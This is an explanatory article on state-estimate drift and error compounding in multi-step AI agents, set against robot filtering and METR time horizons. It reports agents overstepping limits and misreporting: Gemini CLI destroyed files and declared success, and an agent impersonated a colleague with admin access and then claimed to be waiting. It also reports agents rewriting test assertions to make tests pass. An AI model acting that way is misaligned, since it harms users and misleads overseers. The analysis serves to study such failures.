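# How multi-step AI agents drift when their picture of the environment is wrong, and how redundancy limits it

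## State estimates and how multi-step agents use them

A multi-step AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, with later actions depending on the results of earlier ones. Examples include a delivery robot that drives down a corridor and turns in at the right door, and a coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer. Neither has direct access to the facts it needs. The robot steers by an estimate of its position, and the coding agent works from a text record of its actions and their results. If the estimate or the record is wrong and nothing corrects it, later steps build on the mistake and the agent drifts off course. Roboticists have dealt with this for decades, mainly by having the robot track how uncertain its position estimate is and correct the estimate with each sensor reading. Redundancy, such as a second sensor,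 can add a further check. The same problem is harder to measure in language-model agents.

### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's post-mortem. The agent could not rename a folder from inside it, so it proposed to create the new folder and then move the files. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder, and the command failed. The agent carried on as if it had worked and issued commands to move the files to a folder that did not exist. On Windows, according to Gupta, a move to a missing destination renames the file instead, so each file took the same name and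 overwrote the one before, until only the last remained.

Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay about cleaning up after agents, adds that after the moves the agent listed the source folder, found no files there, and declared this stage of the work complete. Gupta then looked for the new folder, did not find it, and asked the agent to undo everything. The agent tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed.

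The overwriting is the least certain part of the account. Gupta wrote that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and had produced the technical explanation with the help of AI, according to a commenter who quotes him in frontpage's copy of the Hacker News discussion. Other commenters disagree about whether the command behaves that way. One says that moving several files to a missing folder stops with an error. Another points out that a file with the new folder's name should have survived, and that the transcript shows none. Microsoft's reference page for the command does not describe the renaming, and it lists a prompt before overwriting as the default outside batch scripts. In every version, though, the agent's record of where the files were was wrong.

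The state is the set of facts about the environment at a given moment that matter for what the agent should do next. In this example, those facts are which folders existed and which files were in them. The state estimate is what the agent takes the state to be. By the first move command, the estimate included a folder that did not exist. Actions are steps the agent takes that can change the state, such as running mkdir or move. Observations are the information the agent gets back, such as a command's output, an error message, or a folder listing.

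The listing of the source folder was, as far as anyone knows, an accurate observation. It was also close to useless for the question at hand, because a source folder with no files in it shows only that the files have left, and not that they have arrived anywhere. A listing of the destination would have settled the matter. (Engineers call that kind of look after an action a read-after-write check.)

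### Acting on a hidden state

The standard mathematical framework for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of possible states s, a set of actions a and a set of observations o. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a takes the environment from s to s′. The observation model P(o | s′) gives the probability of observing o when the environment is in s′. A reward function assigns a value to what happens, and the problem is to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over the whole task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives o but not s.

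Since the agent cannot know s, the best it can do is hold a probability for each possible s. That is the belief state. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, a paper on long-running language-model agents, write it as

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

where h_t is the history of everything the agent has done and observed up to step t. "Belief" is a technical word here and implies nothing about minds. The belief state has a convenient property, which Luo and colleagues credit to a 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues: it is a sufficient statistic for the decision. An agent that keeps b_t and throws the history away can choose as well as an agent that keeps all of it.

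The rule for keeping b_t up to date is the Bayes filter, and it has two steps. Prediction comes after an action and before the agent looks. It pushes the old belief through the transition model:

b⁻(s′) = Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Correction comes when the observation arrives. It multiplies each predicted probability by how likely the observation would be in that state, then rescales so that the total is one:

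b(s′) = P(o | s′) · b⁻(s′) / P(o)

Suppose an agent creates a folder with mkdir, which works 98% of the time (the numbers here are invented). Before checking, the agent should put the probability that the folder exists at 0.98. It then lists the parent folder and doesn't see the new one. Suppose a listing omits an existing folder 1% of the time and, when the folder doesn't exist, correctly omits it 99% of the time. The updated probability is 0.98 × 0.01 divided by (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99), or about 0.33, so the agent should now think the folder probably doesn't exist.

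For the listing that Gemini CLI actually made, the same calculation leaves the probability at 0.98 if the source folder would be empty whether or not the destination folder exists, because the two likelihoods are equal and cancel. An accurate observation can even make the estimate worse if the agent's transition model, its model of what its actions do, is wrong. For example, if the agent assumes that files stay put when the destination is missing, it will treat an empty source folder as strong evidence that the move worked, and the correction step will raise its confidence that the destination folder exists when it does not.

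### The corridor robot

For continuous quantities like position, the sums become integrals, which are usually hard to compute. They are easy if the models are linear and all the errors are normally distributed, because the belief is then always a normal distribution too, and the agent needs to store only its mean and variance. The Bayes filter in this case is the Kalman filter.

Take a robot that starts at a known point in a corridor and moves one metre a step. Each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, from wheel slip and the like. Prediction adds 1 m to the mean and 0.1² = 0.01 m² to the variance. After 25 steps the mean is 25 m and the variance is 0.25 m², so the standard deviation is 0.5 m. Variances add here and standard deviations do not, which is why 25 errors of 0.1 m come to half a metre and not to two and a half. (Errors that all lean the same way grow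 faster than this.)

At that point the robot reads a marker on the wall, which gives its position with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, or a variance of 0.04 m². The correction depends on one number, the Kalman gain:

K = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

The gain, K, is how far the estimate should move toward the reading, as a fraction of the gap between the expected and actual readings. If the expected reading is 25 m and the marker reading is 25.6 m, the new mean is 25 + 0.86 × 0.6 ≈ 25.52 m. The new variance is (1 − K) × 0.25 ≈ 0.034 m², which gives a standard deviation of about 0.19 m.

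That is better than the step count alone (0.5 m) but only slightly better than the marker alone (0.2 m), because by step 25 the step count is too imprecise to add much. If the marker had come at step 4, when the robot's own deviation was 0.2 m, the gain would have been 0.5 and the resulting deviation 0.14 m. With a poor marker whose deviation is 1 m, the gain at step 25 drops to 0.2 and the robot's deviation only falls to about 0.45 m. The filter calculates these weights automatically, but it needs the two error figures to be right. It can't detect that the floor is more slippery than its designer assumed unless someone builds in a check.

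### The same parts in a language-model agent

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, describes how such an agent works. A language model, which takes in text and produces text, is connected to a harness, an ordinary program that gives it tools. Some tools read and edit files, and there is usually a shell, which can run any command. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request known as a tool call. The harness executes the call, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next call. This loop can run for hundreds of rounds. In each round the model works from its context, which typically contains the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, and perhaps notes or a summary of older material.

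| Part | Corridor robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | True position | Files, running programs and whatever else the task touches |
| State estimate | A mean and a variance | Context, notes and summaries |
| Action | A one-metre step | A tool call |
| Observation | A marker reading | Tool output |
| Prediction | Add 1 m to the mean and 0.01 m² to the variance | Text that presumes what a command did |
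| Correction | Move the mean by K times the gap | Whatever the model changes after reading the output |

The bottom two rows match less closely. An ordinary coding agent has no explicitly programmed prediction or correction step. If either happens, it happens while the model generates the next piece of text. Luo and colleagues observe that the context mixes evidence about past states with the model's own intermediate judgments, so it becomes hard to tell which facts still hold. For example, the context may contain a folder listing from forty rounds ago and a guess from three rounds ago, both as plain text.

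Progression of States, the paper's own proposal, makes the estimate explicit. The model keeps a structured record of the things that matter to the task, their conditions and their relations, plus lists of what it still has to find out and what it still has to bring about. After each action, it drafts a new record from the old record, the action and the observation. The Bayes filter takes the same three inputs, but here a language model replaces the arithmetic. Because the model can write its own mistakes into the record, a component named the Belief Sentinel then checks the draft for conflicts, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, or an entry that contradicts the latest observation.

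In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the framework came first overall on all four benchmarks with each of three underlying models. Its relative lead over the strongest alternative reached 22.68 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. That figure is for the whole framework, including a procedure for getting the agent unstuck, so it does not isolate the value of writing the estimate down.

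Even a tidy written record lacks the calibrated uncertainty that the corridor robot has. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of those given 90 per cent confidence turn out to be true. The robot's 0.5 m comes from adding up a measurable error per step, and anyone can test it through repeated measurements with a tape measure. The sentence "the folder now exists" comes with no number. Progression of States attaches a confidence to each entry, but its update rule doesn't tie that confidence to how often such entries are right. The probabilities inside a language model don't directly fill the gap either, because they are probabilities of the next word, not of the condition of a disk. Luo and colleagues cite other work that keeps several weighted hypotheses about the state and applies Bayesian filtering to them, which is closer in form to the robot's filter.

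The robot's gain of 0.86 is a ratio of variances. Without variances, an agent has no principled way to decide how far one puzzling error message should shift its estimate, so it may ignore the message or overreact to it. Worse, a flat assertion in the text can act like a probability of one. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so an agent that follows the rule and gives zero probability to "the folder was never created" will still give it zero after any amount of evidence. Gemini CLI's search for files in a folder that never existed looks much like this, although a language model does not literally follow Bayes's rule and can drop an assertion when a user objects.

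A summary is also not a sufficient statistic. Unlike the belief state, which by construction keeps everything in the history that bears on the decision, a summary keeps only what the summariser included. Zhong and colleagues attribute 28 of their 290 reports at least partly to instructions that had dropped out of the context, as happens when the harness compacts a long session.

### Feedback, and why having it is not enough

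An agent acts without feedback (open loop, in control engineering) when its actions do not depend on anything it observes along the way. The corridor robot does this for its first 25 steps, when it only counts. It acts with feedback, or closed loop, once the marker reading changes where it drives next.

The harness returns the result of every call to a language-model agent, but the agent runs in a closed loop only if those results affect its next actions. Gemini CLI may have misread an error from mkdir, or there may have been no error to read, since the agent itself later suggested that the command "likely failed silently". Either way, the agent went ahead with the moves unchanged, just as it would have if it had sent the whole list of commands at once.

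Zhong and colleagues found that agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of the reported incidents and demonstrated attacks where their reaction is known. People file reports when something has broken, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents miss errors in everyday work.

Returning every result to an agent does little to help it notice an error while the results still look fine. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked the step that, in hindsight, decided the outcome. A language model drafted the labels, and human annotators made the final decisions. The median deciding step was step 7. The median point past which no recovery was observed was around step 12, and the median first outward sign of trouble was around step 16. These three medians were calculated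 separately, so together they don't describe a typical run. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact step numbers may not carry over to newer models.

Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a bad step and "failure" for the final outcome. In dependability engineering, the study of how to build systems that people can rely on, a fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is the wrong result delivered. A wet patch that makes a robot's wheels slip is a fault, the half metre it adds to the position estimate is an error, and a parcel at the wrong door is a failure. In these terms, Gemini CLI's fault was assuming that the mkdir command had succeeded, the error was the imaginary folder in its context, and the failure was the lost files. The command not working would have done no harm by itself, because an agent that noticed could have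 tried again. An error can also stay in the estimate for many steps without causing a failure, and it is easiest to remove during that time.

### Estimate drift, course drift and changed goals

Estimate drift is a growing gap between the state estimate and the true state. Course drift is a growing gap between what the agent's actions bring about and what its plan intended. For the robot a line of algebra connects them:

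true − planned = (true − estimated) + (estimated − planned)

The left side is how far the robot is off course. A controller can reduce only the last term, because it has access only to the estimate and the plan. Suppose it reduces that term to zero, so that after 25 steps the estimate is exactly 25 m, as planned. If the true position is 25.5 m, the robot is still half a metre off course, all of it due to estimation error, and better steering would not have helped.

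Now the marker reads 25.6 m and the estimate moves to 25.52 m. The estimate is off by only 2 cm, but the robot is still half a metre too far along, because correcting the estimate doesn't move the robot. The controller can now act on the discrepancy, because it shows up as a difference between the estimate and the plan. If the robot backs up by 0.52 m, it ends within a couple of centimetres of the plan, give or take the error in that last movement.

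Error in the estimate and deviation from the plan can also occur separately for longer periods. Half a metre of estimate drift along a straight corridor does no harm until the robot has to turn. A robot with a jammed wheel may have an excellent estimate of its position while falling further behind its plan. In the Gemini CLI case, the agent's estimate was wrong, but its own record showed almost no deviation from the plan. According to that record, it had completed every step, so nothing prompted it to stop. Vanlightly calls this "mental model drift" and doubts that an agent in that condition should try to repair the damage, since the repair would start from the same wrong picture.

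A change of goal is a different problem, because the agent may have the facts right but pursue something other than what the user wanted. Zhong and colleagues classified 76 of their reports as wrong goals, including cases where agents rewrote a test's assertions to make it pass when they should have fixed the code. They classified 27 as incorrect tool use. In one of those, the agent had the right goal but was wrong about what its command would do. It tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell expands a bare tilde to that directory.

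One way to tell whether an agent has a wrong picture of its situation or a different goal is to give it the correct facts and see whether it returns to the plan. Gemini CLI more or less passes this test, since it tried to find the files and put them back when Gupta reported the missing folder. The test is harder to apply to old incident reports, because nobody can go back and supply the facts. Some cases are also borderline. An agent that has lost a user's instruction from its context can look as if it has taken up a different goal. If it complies again once someone restores the instruction, the error was in its record of the task.

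## How errors grow over a sequence of steps

The damage from an uncorrected error depends on whether errors at different steps cancel or add up, and on whether the environment shrinks or magnifies an existing error. Some errors level off after a few steps, while others grow exponentially.

### Noise, bias and instability

If the corridor robot passes no markers, its independent errors of 0.1 m per step add up to a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 m after 100 steps. Some steps are too long and others too short, so the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

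Suppose the wheels are also slightly worn, so that every step falls 2 cm short. This error is a bias, meaning it always has the same direction, so it adds up to 2 m after 100 steps. The bias is hard to see early on because after 4 steps it is only 8 cm, against 20 cm of noise. The two are equal at 25 steps, and by 400 steps the bias is 8 m and the noise only 2 m. A designer who tests the robot only on short runs can therefore miss the error that matters most on long ones. The robot's Kalman filter doesn't reveal the bias, since it still gives a standard deviation of 1 m at step 100.

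A bias in direction is worse because each small turn affects every metre that follows, so the sideways error grows roughly with the square of the distance. If a robot on an open floor turns by an unnoticed tenth of a degree per metre, after 100 m it points 10 degrees off course and is about 8.7 m to one side of its intended straight path.

So far an existing position error has simply stayed where it was. More generally, write x for the error now, x′ for the error one step later and w for whatever new error the step adds:

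x′ = ax + w

The number a is the factor by which an existing error is multiplied at each step. In the corridor, a = 1. If the robot could sense its offset from the plan and remove a tenth of it at each step, a would be 0.9. An initial error would then shrink to about half a per cent of its size in 50 steps, and new errors of at most W per step could add up to no more than W / (1 − 0.9) = 10W. The error from the 2 cm bias would level off at 20 cm, and the error from the noise would level off at a standard deviation of about 23 cm.

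With a = 1.1, the same 50 steps multiply an initial error by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so an error of 1 cm becomes 1.17 m. Reversing a car with a trailer is an example of a > 1, because a slight angle between the two grows until the driver steers against it.

These growth laws also determine how much a designer gains from better parts. The last column below shows what happens if every error, including the initial one, becomes ten times smaller.

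| Case | Condition | Growth over n steps | Steps before the error reaches a given size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Independent errors, a = 1 | √n | 100 times as many |
| Bias | Errors in one direction, a = 1 | n | 10 times as many |
| Stable system | a = 0.9 | Levels off | No simple multiple, since the ceiling itself falls tenfold |
| Unstable system | a = 1.1 | 1.1ⁿ | About 24 more |

In an unstable system, then, a tenfold improvement in accuracy buys about 24 steps. Frequent correction is worth far more.

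### When one failed step ends the task

Many errors are all-or-nothing, such as being wrong about whether a folder exists. In the simplest model of these errors, each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. With p = 0.99, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

To find the longest task that the agent can complete with probability s, set p^t = s and solve for t:

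t = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, this gives a horizon of 69 steps if p = 0.99 and 693 if p = 0.999, so making failures ten times rarer makes the horizon ten times longer. At p = 0.99, raising s to 0.8 shortens the horizon to 22 steps, and raising it to 0.99 shortens it to exactly one step.

A well-known argument applies this formula to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this argument to Yann LeCun and others. Their reply is that one error rate can't describe all tokens. Most tokens follow from grammar and nearby text, and a small share, which they put at roughly 5 to 10%, depends on distant context. They call the second kind key tokens and propose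 two rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all other tokens. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest have no errors, the chance of a correct answer is about 40%. The single-rate formula, which applies the 1% rate to all 1,000 tokens, gives 0.004%.

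If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, success still decays exponentially, but about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, which would make the decay slower than exponential. Success would fall as a power of n if k grew with the logarithm of n, and would eventually stop falling if k stopped growing. They say that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

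The hypothesis is also less plausible for an agent than for an essay on one subject, because a longer task usually involves more decisions that matter. The reply does show, however, that a 1% error rate per token is the wrong number to put into the formula. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and still succeeds half the time can make at most about seven fatal errors per million tokens on average. Many wrong tokens do no harm, and the model corrects others later.

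### Recovery changes the growth law

The formula p^t assumes that an agent never recovers from an error. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step. Without recovery, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Summed over 100 steps, this gives an average of about 37 steps off course.

Now give the agent a 10% chance of returning at each step that it is lost. If u is the chance of being off course now, the chance one step later is

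u′ = 0.9u + 0.01(1 − u)

This levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 9%, and the total over 100 steps is about 8 lost steps. The gap widens over 1,000 steps, to about 901 lost steps without recovery and 90 with it. Recovery limits the buildup of errors here, as a = 0.9 did for position errors.

To do as well over 100 steps, an agent that cannot recover would have to cut its chance of leaving the course from 1% to about 0.175% per step, a nearly sixfold reduction. In this example, an agent therefore gains more from trying to recover at each step, even if each attempt usually fails, than from halving its error rate.

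The calculation counts time spent off course, which suits a robot that can return to its route after leaving it. But if an agent overwrites the only copy of a file, returning to the plan ten steps later doesn't bring the file back. For irreversible damage like this, p^t remains the right model.

### Learning from an expert's recordings

Imitation learning uses recordings of an expert to train an agent to choose the action the expert chose in each state. Suppose the agent picks a different action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step of the task is worth at most one point. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved that over H steps the agent loses at most on the order of min(H, εH²) points, a much weaker guarantee than the loss of about εH one might expect.

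Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short argument for it. The agent makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it fails that step and every later one, H − t + 1 in total. Multiplying this count by the probability and summing over t gives an expected loss below both H and εH². For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the sum is about 37. This is the same calculation as the one without recovery above.

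The agent may stay lost because the recordings cover only the states that the expert reached. If the expert never leaves the road, the recordings don't show how to get back onto it. After one mistake the agent can be in a state that no recording covers, where ε doesn't constrain what it does. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

No learning method avoids the problem on every task. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for any learner, there is a task with |S| states and H steps on which the loss after N recordings is at least on the order of |S|H²/N. A task twice as long therefore needs about four times as many recordings for the same loss. The bound holds even if the agent can ask the expert for the right action during training, as in the DAgger method.

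The bound describes the worst case, though, and on many tasks errors grow more slowly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, an agent that copies the expert can learn to match the expert's performance from a single recording.

Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps because the agent can then work out a route back. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) show in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that an agent that knows the transition probabilities exactly can reduce its loss to the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N, where |S| is the number of states, H is the number of steps and N is the number of recordings. They also show that no method can improve on the 3/2 power in general once there are three or more states. For the same loss, a task twice as long then needs about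 2.8 times as many recordings, instead of four times as many.

### Why continuous actions are harder to copy

ε is a useful measure when the agent chooses from a list, such as a list of commands, but not when it chooses a steering angle. A robot may match the expert to within a thousandth of a degree and still almost never choose exactly the same angle. Then ε is 1, and the bound min(H, εH²) equals H, the largest possible loss.

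*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an agent can make very large errors in use even when the measured distance between its actions and the expert's was small in training. This holds under assumptions that seem to favour the learner. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that small changes in the state lead to small changes in its action. The system is also stable, with disturbances dying out exponentially both when nobody controls it and when the expert does.

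The difficulty comes from limits on the learner, which sees only recordings, doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise. It must also produce a simple policy, meaning that the action is a smooth function of the current state, plus at most some random noise that is the same in every state. Under these conditions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the policy's error in use over H steps is at least of the order of 1.05^H times the error that a learner can reach on the expert's own states. 1.05^H is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, but the error stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

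Errors can explode even in a stable system. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any simple policy the learner chooses raises a from below one to above one in at least one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a problem, sending no control signal gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller ones in the end.

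The figure 1.05 comes from the paper's constructed example and is not an estimate for real robots. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain copying works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states, and that more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), avoid the problem in their example. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in error.

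A language-model agent mostly chooses among discrete tokens, such as when it picks a command or writes a line of code. The exponential result therefore applies mainly to robots, and the quadratic result more closely describes a language model trained on recorded runs.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

An agent that knows its environment's dynamics does better in both sets of results, which is one reason to learn them. A learned world model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. To compare plans, the agent runs each one inside the model. The model predicts the state after the first step, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on. Engineers call this a rollout.

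Each prediction adds some error, and the model then treats the slightly wrong state as if it were the true one. If each step adds an error of at most e, and the model magnifies an existing error by at most a factor L, the error after H steps is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With e = 1 mm and H = 50, that limit is just under 1 cm for L = 0.9, 5 cm for L = 1 and about 1.16 m for L = 1.1. Single predictions are equally accurate in all three cases, so a developer can't tell them apart by checking only next-step predictions, and has to compare whole rollouts with recorded runs of the same length.

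A small error in the dynamics has the same effect. If a quantity stays constant but the model predicts 2% growth per step, its next-step predictions are nearly right, but its prediction for 50 steps ahead is 2.7 times the true value.

In practice e is not fixed either. The developer trains the model on real states, but a long rollout reaches states unlike any of them, where predictions are usually worse. This is the same covariate shift, now inside the planner. Searching through many plans for the one with the best predicted outcome can add to the problem, because a plan can look best when the model is wrong about it. An agent that carries out only the first few actions, looks at the result and plans again does not rely on the later steps of a rollout being exact.

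A bad rollout is an error about the future, unlike the corridor robot's estimate drift, which is an error about its current position. An agent can know exactly where it is and still choose a poor plan. The bad rollout leads to estimate drift if the agent then skips the observation and records the predicted state as its new estimate. In the Gemini CLI case, the agent predicted that a folder would exist and then recorded that it did.

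### Task length in human time

Language-model agents often have no natural unit for a step, since one tool call may list a folder and the next may rewrite a program. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR makes this prediction by running agents on a set of software tasks and fitting a curve to their success rates.

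The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article based on reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

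Those two figures are second-hand, and the measurements have become less certain as the horizons have grown. Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the rest of the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) introduced the current version of its measure in January with 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The tasks are also well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much office work.

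An agent with a 50% horizon of a week fails half the tasks of that length. Most users would want to know the 80% or 99% horizon. METR (2026) explains that its 80% figure is not a fully independent measurement. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so better results on hard tasks can tilt it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent does no worse on easy ones. Estimating a 99% horizon from a 50% one requires assuming the shape of the curve, which researchers disagree about.

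### The dispute over hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. In the formula p^t, it is 1 − p at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate roughly describes METR's data, with steps replaced by the minutes a human would need for the task. An agent would then have a half-life. If it completed half of one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

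The proposal predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise. By eye, the constant-hazard curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter, but Ord did not compare them formally.

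Human performance did not fit a constant hazard rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the curve combines results from people of different ability.

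In February 2026 he changed his mind about the agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The shape κ controls the hazard, which is constant for κ = 1, falls over time for κ < 1 and rises for κ > 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. Ord puts them at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

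The shape matters most far from the 50% horizon. If three curves share the same 50% horizon, they imply these success rates:

| Shape κ | Task a tenth as long | Task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (agents) | 84% | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 20% |

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes under a constant hazard and 37 seconds under a Weibull model with κ = 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better overall than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain, which seems right.

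Ord interpreted κ < 1 to mean that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. He had raised another explanation in a 2025 footnote, which is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk per step and the other half 10%, and that the risk never changes within a task. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. By step 50, almost every hard task has failed, and the average hazard among the remaining tasks has dropped to 1.1%. The combined curve declines just as it would if agents became more reliable during a task.

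### What repeated runs can show

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, November 2026) makes this objection precise. When the slope β of METR's curve is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture in which the hazard rises within every task. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same success rate at every task length. The same is true of a Weibull fit with κ < 1.

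Running the same task several times helps show whether the hazard really falls or only appears to fall because some tasks are harder than others. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent completes 50-step tasks 30.5% of the time. If it tries each task twice, it succeeds both times on 18.3% of them, because the successes cluster on the easy tasks. If all tasks were alike and the hazard really did fall from 5.5% to 1.1%, the two attempts would be independent, and the agent would succeed both times on only 0.305², or 9.3%, of tasks.

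Comparing repeated successes with success on longer tasks tests whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice on a task as to succeed once on a task twice as long. In the example, the agent completes 18.3% of 100-step tasks, so with constant hazards it would succeed on both of two attempts at the same 50-step task 18.3% of the time. Two successes are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long if hazards rise within tasks, and more than twice as long if they fall. With a Weibull hazard of shape k inside each task, the ratio of the longer length to the shorter is 2^(1/k).

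The same rule works for four runs, where a constant hazard would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of 4. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring four successes out of four shortens the horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. On this model, the smaller factor suggests a rising hazard.

Zhao's own, more cautious analysis of METR's public data finds no support for a falling hazard in any of the 95% intervals from its main tests, though this doesn't rule one out. In the older data release, the intervals for all five of the most capable models point to a rising hazard, even when the comparison uses only runs from different batches. (Runs launched together might share a fault that makes their results agree.) In the newer release, the intervals for three of five models point to a rise. But when Zhao keeps only the tasks in that release for which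 METR timed people, none of the ten most capable models shows a clear rise.

This analysis depends on assumptions that the data can't test. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and long tasks must have the same spread of difficulty as short ones. Measuring a hazard within a task also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If long tasks are instead harder for agents than their human times suggest, the same numbers would appear even if the hazard didn't rise during a run. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and takes responsibility for having checked it.

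A declining horizon curve is no reason to trust an agent more after it has worked for a long time. This negative result follows from the mathematics of mixtures and needs no assumption about METR's runs, so it is stronger than the evidence for a rising hazard, which is suggestive. That evidence would fit with agents building on their own mistakes, or with models making more errors once their context contains errors (self-conditioning), but it doesn't favor either explanation.

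Labels on individual steps give more direct evidence. In the study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, the median deciding step in failed runs was step 7, which suggests that much of the risk comes early. But the median alone doesn't give a hazard rate, which also requires the number of runs still on course at each step. Zhao proposes running the same task many times at several lengths, with each shorter version serving as the start of the longer ones, so that difficulty and length no longer vary together. Deliberately inserting errors into these runs would also show how often agents recover.

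## How language-model agents lose track of the state

A false statement in a language-model agent's context looks the same as a true one. The agent may have misread a result, invented a fact, kept a fact that is no longer true, or relied on a summary that left out a condition.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's login to the chat and used it to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes without the agent copying the repository.

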